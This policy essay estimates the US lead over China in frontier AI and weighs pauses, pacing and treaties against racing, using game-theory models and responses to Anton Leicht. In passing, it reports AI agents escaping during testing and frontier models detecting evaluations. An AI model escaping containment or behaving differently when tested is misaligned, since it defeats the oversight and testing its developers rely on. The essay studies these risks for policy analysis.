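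Release dates are a poor measure of capability because companies' public models improve in jumps. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, noted that the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 only seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5. On benchmark results alone, China seemed to have caught up. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Kimi K3 ranked third in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released better models.

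The estimated lead also depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would be almost seven months. The difference probably arises because the four-month figure depends on when the last big American jump happened, not on how large it was.

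Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, whereas Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out, so ChinaTalk's analyst adds two months to the estimated American lead. That adjustment fits a forecast from June 2026, when a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai predicted that China would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. METR had tested an early version of Mythos in March, so even if he was right, China would be about nine months behind.

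Other estimates are similar. NDTV reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind in 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In June, David Sacks put the gap at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Chris McGuire told a CFR discussion that the American and British governments had jointly judged Kimi K3 to be closer to six months behind in hacking ability, though Moonshot claimed it was comparable to the best American models. The gap may have widened since then. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives an estimate of up to nine months, as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and American models.

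The main exception is Stanford University's AI Index, which put the gap at only 2.7 percent. That figure comes from Arena, a leaderboard where people choose the better of two anonymous answers and models are rated much as chess players are. According to The Next Web (2026), the leading American model scored 1,503 and the leading Chinese model 1,464. Dividing the 39-point difference by 1,464 gives 2.7 percent, but that percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. A 39-point lead means winning about 56 percent of the time. Arena also measures which answers people like, which is a poor guide to whether a model can do weeks of research by itself.

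The first premise therefore holds. The United States leads by between three and nine months, and a long pause could erase that lead.

### What 16 times the computing power should buy

The Institute for Progress estimated the American lead from computing power instead of test scores. According to ChinaTalk's summary, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, the institute estimates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months.

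A sixteenfold difference in compute is four doublings, so this estimate treats each doubling as worth about three and a quarter months. Distillation is then worth two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The remaining lead of 6.5 months is close to Epoch AI's average, although the two methods use different evidence.

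That agreement is reassuring, but the ratio of 16 is uncertain. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, which found that the United States had 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14 percent, a ratio of about five. The analysis covers each country's total capacity, not what the top laboratories can use, so it doesn't refute the institute's figure. But if five were the right ratio, compute alone would produce a lead of less than eight months, leaving almost nothing for distillation to explain.

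The value of a doubling of compute is uncertain too. Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten that ten times the compute is worth one to two years, which implies that 16 times is worth about 14 to 29 months. If he is right, China would be gaining far more than 6.5 months from drafting, better research or something else.

There is also little direct evidence on distillation. The institute calibrated its estimate partly on experiments by DeepSeek. In one, described in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model. This shows that copying can work very well, but the small model was learning from a much stronger one made by the same company. A large Chinese model copying an American rival that hides its reasoning would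 probably gain less. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as very uneven, with huge gains for some abilities, especially where a laboratory has no training process of its own.

### Why a follower slows when the leader slows

American developers have no stronger models to copy, so they increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Reinforcement learning takes up more than half of their computing resources, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. A Chinese developer can obtain some of the same skills at much lower cost by training on an American model's answers.

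Besides copying answers, followers can draft by waiting for prices to fall. Developers pay a premium for new datasets and for the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning, and suppliers often sell the same material more widely and cheaply months later. ChinaTalk gives the example of two identical laboratories, one of which waits and buys this material for a tenth of the price. It gets the same results and can spend the savings on something else. Followers also learn which methods work from blog posts, conversations and theft. For these reasons, ChinaTalk's analyst thinks drafting is worth somewhat more than the 6.5 months attributed to distillation.

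Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but can't overtake it while being pulled. Epoch AI similarly concludes that developers with less compute can keep up by finding better methods faster than their rivals, copying rivals' methods, or training on rivals' models, but that only the first gives them a chance to pass the leader. Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, seems to agree. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that he banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because copying Claude could close the gap but would make it "difficult to truly surpass."

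Some hawks also think China depends heavily on copying. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that without distillation, the American lead might be far longer than seven months. It cites as evidence the steady lag of a few months between the best American and Chinese models. But a steady difference in computing power would also produce a steady lag, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. If the institute is right, its conclusion supports Casar.

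American companies are trying to end distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says testers trying to recover its models' hidden reasoning succeeded less than 1 percent of the time, down from 54 percent. ChinaTalk gives two reasons to doubt that this will be enough. Resellers offer Chinese customers access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and a coding model's edits and tests remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden. Chinese developers can train on those actions and check the code by running it.

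### Slower training or later release

How a slowdown affects the American lead depends on what it slows. Limits on compute or automated research slow the development of new models. Delaying release lets development continue but keeps new models from customers and from anyone trying to copy them.

ChinaTalk expects limits on compute to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. If American companies permanently gave up half of their training compute, their compute advantage would fall from 16 times to eight. At three and a quarter months per doubling, the lead from compute alone would fall from 13 months to just under ten. If distillation still let China recover 6.5 months, the United States would be about three months ahead. If it let China recover half of the gap instead, the lead would be almost five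 months. Giving up three-quarters of training compute would be much riskier, since it could reduce the American lead to about three months or eliminate it.

The effect of limiting automated research on the American lead is harder to estimate. In its August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP) found conflicting evidence on whether automation was already speeding up AI. Anthropic's tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a faster trend, but Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration. If automation adds little to progress, limiting it would barely reduce the lead, though it would also accomplish little. The pacing described in the report would begin only after research crossed a danger threshold, and would encourage companies to move compute to customers or safety work. Under that pacing, progress could still be faster than it is today.

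A delay in release might not reduce the real American lead at all. Suppose American companies held every new model for an extra six months. Judged by release dates, China would seem to have almost caught up, but its developers would be copying models six months older than before. If they depended entirely on copying, they would eventually fall back to seven months behind the public American models and 13 months behind the private ones. They do not depend on it entirely, so the real gap would grow by less, if at all. ChinaTalk thinks it would probably hold steady and might widen.

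There is also a military case for delaying public releases. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, has argued that distillation undermines the advantage the armed forces get from American models, and that giving the military access before the public would help preserve it. Delays would not stop spies, however. CNAS (2026) lists industrial espionage as a separate way for China to close the gap, and a powerful model is even more attractive to steal when nobody outside the company can use it.

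For campaigners, the main problem with release delays is that they do little to prevent loss of control, since agents can escape during testing, as OpenAI's did in July. A company that keeps building stronger models without releasing them may be no safer, and IFP warns that a growing gap between private and public models could concentrate power in the company. The kind of slowdown that gives up the least of the American lead therefore also does the least to prevent loss of control, which is the campaigners' main fear.

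### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how long the lead might last if American progress stopped. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Assume that the United States is seven months ahead and that both countries now advance at the same pace. American progress then stops completely for T months, while China continues at a fraction c of its present pace. The remaining lead in months is

lead = 7 − cT.

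China catches up after seven months if its progress is unaffected (c = 1), and after 14 months if it advances at half speed (c = 0.5).

In reality c would change during the pause. At first, Chinese developers could still learn a lot from the American models already on sale. As they caught up, there would be less left to copy, and they would have to rely more on their own discoveries. Suppose that half of China's present pace comes from its own work and half from drafting, and that the drafting half shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap:

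c = 0.5 + 0.5 × (lead ÷ 7).

China then starts at full speed, slows to three-quarters speed when the gap is three and a half months, and is at half speed when it catches up. The lead after T months is 14e^(−T/14) − 7, which reaches zero in just under ten months. The table shows how many months of lead would remain after stops of different lengths.

| American stop | c = 1 | c = 0.5 | c falls from 1 to 0.5 |
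|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 5.6 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| 60 days | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| 90 days | 4.0 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Six months | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Open-ended | Gone after 7 months | Gone after 14 months | Gone after about 10 months |

Anthropic delayed its next training run by six weeks. The table overstates how much this reduced the American lead, because the other American companies kept working. It also overstates the effect of a single 60 to 90 day wait under Dario Amodei's proposal, since other research would continue, though the effects of repeated waits could add up.

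The outcome of a six-month pause, the minimum in the 2023 letter, is less clear. The United States would still be ahead in all three columns, but its starting lead is uncertain. If China did not slow, a starting lead of four months instead of seven would put China two months ahead at the end, while a lead of nine months would leave the United States three months ahead.

The Sanders-Casar pause would probably last more than a year. After 12 months, the United States would have one month of its lead left if c were 0.5 and would be behind in the other two cases. A permanent ban would eventually eliminate the lead unless China stopped too.

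Pacing would shrink the lead much less, because American companies would keep advancing. If they advance at a fraction a of their present pace, and Chinese companies at a fraction c of theirs, the lead after T months is 7 − (c − a)T months. With American progress at half speed and Chinese progress at three-quarters speed, for example, the lead would last 28 months. If China slowed by as much as the United States, the lead would not shrink.

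The Institute for Progress estimated how far distillation has moved China forward, not how fast China would move without it, so its estimate doesn't give the true value of c. But it suggests a rough upper limit on how long the lead could last. If every benefit of drafting disappeared on the day the Americans stopped, Chinese developers would have to make up about 13 months of progress by themselves. At their present pace that would take about 13 months, almost as long as in the column for c = 0.5. In practice they would keep some of what they had learned and could still copy existing models, so they would probably catch up sooner.

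Successfully blocking distillation would lengthen the American lead, but it would also make China less dependent on American progress, so a later pause would slow China less. A lead of 13 months with c at 1 lasts about as long as a lead of 7 months with c at 0.5. Blocking distillation would still help, because it would make China less likely to close the gap by copying during the pause.

The calculation treats every lost month as permanent, which is probably too pessimistic for a short pause. If the United States leads because it has more chips, and those chips are still there when training resumes, the lead should tend to widen again. A hawk would reply that something decisive could still happen while the lead is small.

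### Why China might slow less

Some Chinese progress does not come from copying. Chan told the House China committee that distillation does not fully explain the success of Chinese laboratories, which have published real innovations. AI Under Heaven credits them with leading research on efficiency, such as a DeepSeek technique that reduces the memory a model needs. ChinaTalk responds that such discoveries also spread to American companies, which have far more compute for experiments and make more discoveries of their own. That is a good reason to doubt that China is ahead in research, but during an American pause China would only need to continue its own research to gain ground.

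The effect would also vary by company. Interconnected argues that independent laboratories distil because they lack data, whereas those owned by large technology companies can use data from the parent's other businesses. Alibaba and ByteDance might therefore slow less than smaller rivals, which matters because the American lead depends on the best Chinese company. But Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, which suggests that it uses American models too.

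Chips matter at least as much. According to 80,000 Hours, American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some legally, smuggle some and rent even more abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. According to McGuire, the White House has said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

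The estimate of 16 times already includes rented chips, so they are not an extra reason to doubt it, but China could rent more of them during a pause. Doubling its compute relative to America's would be worth another three and a quarter months. Washington can do more about this than about any other part of the problem. The Commerce Department has tightened its rules on renting, and Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese ones is unreliable and poorly documented. The export controls that hawks want would therefore lower c and make an American slowdown safer.

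Researchers can move abroad more easily than chips can. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg 2026) reports Stanford's finding that the flow of technology experts to the United States has slowed to a trickle. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* warns that the Trump administration could waste the American lead by pushing Chinese researchers out of the country. A long ban on frontier work might also drive researchers away, because ambitious ones would have a reason to go where it was legal. If enough of them went to China, c could rise above 1. If c reached 1.25, China would close a seven-month gap in less than six months.

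The calculation is least useful if AI begins to improve itself, because it assumes that a month of work always produces the same amount of progress. Suppose automated research made progress ten times faster. A Chinese company that automated its research while seven months behind an American rival that had stopped would catch up in about three weeks. If an American company automated its research first, one month would add nine months to its lead over a rival still moving at today's pace.

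China may also be closer in the abilities that would start this process. AI research is mostly software work, and ChinaTalk finds that China is nearest to the United States in agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests programs by itself. This is also where China seems to have benefited most from following American work, according to ChinaTalk. The average gap of seven months could therefore overstate the time available.

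## When racing is better than stopping

A lead over China is worth protecting only if whoever builds superintelligence first can control it and gains a decisive advantage, which is the fourth premise of the China objection.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt both parts. They point out that it is difficult to predict what a system will learn in training, and that frontier models can often detect when they are being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring. To question the decisive advantage, they cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

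Nobody knows how likely loss of control is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) assumes a 15 percent risk of catastrophe when states race. It cites median forecasts of human extinction, which are often around 5 percent, and a large survey in which between 38 and 51 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters on a similar scale. Since a policy that makes sense at 5 percent may be reckless at 50, it is more useful to ask how high the risk must be before stopping is the better choice.

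### How competition erodes safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman wrote the founding model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, the team sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

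The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses

s = μ ÷ (e × n),

or complete safety if the result is above 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team takes half the possible precautions, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger entirely.

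Knowing more about rivals can make the race more dangerous. If the two teams in the first example know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent. The leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is little when its rival is close.

Campaigners can cite this model as a reason to reduce hostility with China. Hawks can cite it as a reason for export controls, because a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions without losing the race. But it can't show whether stopping would be better than racing, because some team always builds the AI in the model. Armstrong and colleagues also left out enmity above 1, so the model doesn't cover anyone who would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

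### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) accepts the assumptions behind a race and argues that those assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. Advocates of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. A rival would then have the same motive to attack the leader's project as under mutual assured AI malfunction. A rival whose spies could steal the research might keep up without attacking, but the leader would lose its advantage.

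An advantage that large would probably also require very fast improvement, which would leave little time to work out how to control the system. Even if the system were obedient, the few people who directed it would have enormous power over everyone else in their country, which might end the democracy they were racing to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. In their illustration, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

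Suppose a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability r. It can expect 10r from holding back and 1 + r from racing, so it should hold back if r is more than one in nine. This is why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still work. But the result depends heavily on the value of 10 for joint restraint, which they chose for illustration. If that value were only 3, a government should hold back only if it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same.

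They also give an example in which a government would build superintelligence despite the danger. The United States expects a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds the system, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, so it builds the system. An agreement could remove the 20 percent risk, but stopping alone would not, so their argument supports a treaty rather than a unilateral pause.

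Their weakest claim is that inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI. The strongest models are general-purpose, so a treaty would also have to restrict ordinary frontier training, as Scher and colleagues propose.

Roussel and colleagues find that either kind of game is possible, depending on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning. Suppose two states are level, only the winner benefits, and both are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. Their formulas then give these results:

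- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times what winning is worth, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause.
- Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

In an unequal race, the leader can pause while the follower races, which is the outcome hawks fear. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both states made the same choice, this happens in a range from about 1.4 to 3.6 times the value of winning.

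A real ban would look worse than pausing does in these results, because a state that pauses can still win. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, and the model assumes that it does so safely, so this is closer to very careful pacing. The seven researchers, two of whom work for the Future of Life Institute, cite Biden's 2023 order as evidence that governments increasingly fear loss of control, but they don't mention that Trump revoked it.

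### A worked example

The following model is an illustration, not a forecast. Let p be the chance that superintelligence escapes control, whoever builds it. The values to the United States are:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Controlled American superintelligence | 1 |
| No superintelligence | 0.6 |
| Controlled Chinese superintelligence | 0.2 |
| Loss of control | 0 |

If both countries race, assume that one of them succeeds and that the United States has an 80 percent chance of being first. Racing is then worth

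(0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2)(1 − p) = 0.84(1 − p).

A mutual halt is worth 0.6. If the United States halts alone, assume a 70 percent chance that China builds superintelligence anyway. A unilateral halt is then worth

0.7 × 0.2(1 − p) + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.14(1 − p) + 0.18.

Racing is better than a mutual halt when 0.84(1 − p) is more than 0.6, or when p is below about 0.29. It is better than stopping alone when 0.70(1 − p) is more than 0.18, or when p is below about 0.74. Between those two values of p, a mutual halt is the best choice, but racing is still better than stopping alone. Above 0.74, even stopping alone is better than racing.

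The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | A mutual halt beats racing above | Stopping alone beats racing above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Chinese superintelligence is worth 0 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| Chinese superintelligence is worth 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| No superintelligence is worth 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| No superintelligence is worth 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| The United States has a 60% chance of being first | 0.12 | 0.67 |
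| China has a 30% chance of building it after an American halt | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| China is certain to build it after an American halt | 0.29 | Never |

If we expect Chinese superintelligence to be worse, a treaty becomes slightly more attractive, because China could get superintelligence by winning a race, and stopping alone becomes less attractive. If the US is less likely to win, perhaps because its lead is shorter, the case for a mutual halt is considerably stronger.

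The value of a world without superintelligence has the largest effect on the first threshold. If that value is 0.6, a 15 percent risk does not justify even a perfect treaty. At 0.8, a 5 percent risk is enough, and above 0.84 a mutual halt is better at any risk. Someone who thinks ordinary AI could provide most of the benefits should choose a high value, while someone who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases might choose a low one.

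The model treats a halt as permanent, which undervalues a successful pause. If a mutual pause reduced p from 0.5 to 0.2 and the race then resumed with the same odds, the result would be worth 0.67, compared with 0.42 for racing immediately and 0.6 for never building superintelligence. The model also assumes that racing does not raise p, although Armstrong and his co-authors give good reasons to think it would.

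### Disagreements about risk and about China

Two people who agree about everything China would do can still disagree about a treaty. With the original values, someone who puts p at 0.1 should reject even a perfectly enforced mutual halt, while someone who puts it at 0.5 should want one. Evidence that AI is hard to control might change the first person's mind, but better inspections would not.

Others agree about the risk but disagree about China. Let q be the chance that China builds superintelligence after an American halt, either because it never agreed to stop or because it cheated. If p is 0.5, an American halt is worth 0.6 − 0.5q, which is more than racing if q is below 36 percent. A hawk who puts q at 70 percent should therefore favor racing, while a campaigner who puts it at 20 percent should favor stopping. Inspections could settle their disagreement by lowering q. If p were only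 0.3, q would have to be below 3 percent for a halt to be better, so people who see less danger need much better verification to accept a treaty.

The model also shows when a government would be tempted to cheat. If China stopped and the United States secretly continued with a project that was certain to succeed, the project would be worth 1 − p to the United States. Keeping the agreement is worth 0.6, so cheating is better whenever p is below 0.4. Between 0.29 and 0.4, the United States faces a prisoner's dilemma, because it prefers a mutual halt to a race but would do better still by cheating. Between 0.4 and 0.74 it faces a trust dilemma, because it would keep the agreement if it trusted China to do the same. If Chinese leaders valued the outcomes for their own side similarly, they too would be tempted to cheat when their own estimate of p was below 0.4, so persuading them that AI is dangerous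 could matter as much as inspecting their data centres.

The same distinction applies to companies. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported a growing consensus that AI might have to slow down but that no laboratory could risk doing so alone. That is also true in a trust dilemma. The situation would be a prisoner's dilemma only if each laboratory also wanted to keep going after all the others had stopped. A month earlier, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic had said that a credible slowdown would need leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify one another's compliance. This position fits the middle of the model, where a mutual halt is best and stopping alone is worse than racing.

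### Anton Leicht's case against campaigning for a pause

Even someone who wants a mutual halt might help bring about a unilateral one. Anton Leicht (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie think tank, argues in *Press Play To Continue* that people who worry mainly about catastrophe should oppose a pause for this reason. He published the essay in March, after Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres.

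He thinks AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have expected. Progress depends on huge data centres that governments can find, several private companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. A pause could ruin the investors who fund AI development. Developers might then start again in places and with methods that are harder to monitor.

Leicht expects politicians to pass a domestic pause first, with a vague promise to deal with the rest of the world later. The coalition for a pause joins the populist left and right, and includes people worried about jobs, electricity and the power of technology companies. Most of these groups have more influence than people worried about extinction, so their priorities would survive negotiations over the law. Politicians would also want a victory before the presidential primaries, and a treaty would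 take years. Under a domestic pause, he argues, computing power, money and talent would move abroad, and a single country that refused to join could become a haven for all three.

In the model, at p = 0.5, a mutual halt is worth 0.6, racing 0.42 and a unilateral halt 0.25. A successful campaign would be better than racing only if it had at least a 49 percent chance of producing a mutual halt. At p = 0.7, an 8 percent chance would be enough. So Leicht's warning should worry someone who thinks the danger is substantial much more than someone who thinks disaster is likely.

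The case against a unilateral pause is harder to make to people who care only about catastrophe. To them, a controlled Chinese superintelligence is no worse than none. If the risk of losing control is the same everywhere, stopping alone is always safer than racing, because it leaves a 30 percent chance that nobody builds the system. With the odds in the example, racing would be safer only if loss of control were more than 1.6 times as likely in China as in the United States. Leicht gives reasons why development might be less safe elsewhere but does not estimate how much less. The model by Armstrong and his colleagues suggests that Chinese development might instead be safer, because China would have less need to cut corners once its main competitor had stopped.

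### Replies to Leicht

*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a pause is meant to provide more time, not to restart the race under new conditions. Leicht conceded that his essay had not developed this point well. He answered that a pause would hurt AI companies so badly that others would look for different routes to advanced AI, some designed to avoid detection. His answer is plausible for a long halt to construction, but much less plausible for a short pause that lets companies keep selling their existing models.

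The reply also predicts that the American national security establishment would strongly oppose a unilateral pause, so the president would either veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht pointed out that this would require officials strong enough to delay the pause for months or years of talks but unable or unwilling to stop it. His critic thought Leicht's own scenario was just as narrow, since it needs safety advocates powerful enough to make a pause popular but too weak to influence its terms.

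The bills so far support Leicht on this point. Neither the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill nor the later Sanders-Casar bill would make the American halt depend on what other countries do, though the first would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable safety laws.

He predicted the politics less well. He expected the pause campaign to leave no room for moderates, because Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman had rejected the data-centre bill outright, in terms such as "idiocy" and "China First". By September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI supported pacing, a moderate version of the same idea. *AI 185 Preference Cascade* said that month that it was suddenly "not so crazy" to think a superintelligence ban might pass. This shift shows that radical demands had not made moderate ones impossible, though it doesn't prove that they helped, because the attack on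 Hugging Face probably did more to cause it than the pause campaign did.

Leicht's alternative begins with transparency, safety reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Governments would then build up a market of independent auditors and use their findings to design narrow rules. He supports the Great American AI Act as a start on the necessary federal institutions, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Many hawks could accept these steps, since none requires American companies to stop training.

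The main objection is that there may not be enough time. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* made this point about Amodei's earlier proposal to start with transparency laws, which it called "dangerously naive" if powerful AI was only a year or two away. Leicht hopes to have his plan working within "months to years", so the same criticism applies to it if it takes years.

Leicht's critic on LessWrong also asks what happens if the auditors find a system too dangerous and conclude that only a global pause would reduce the risk enough. Leicht's third step could include an order to stop training a particular model, but he does not say whether it would. If it did, the government would face the same problem with Chinese developers as under Amodei's plan, and it would have to negotiate a solution after the danger had appeared.
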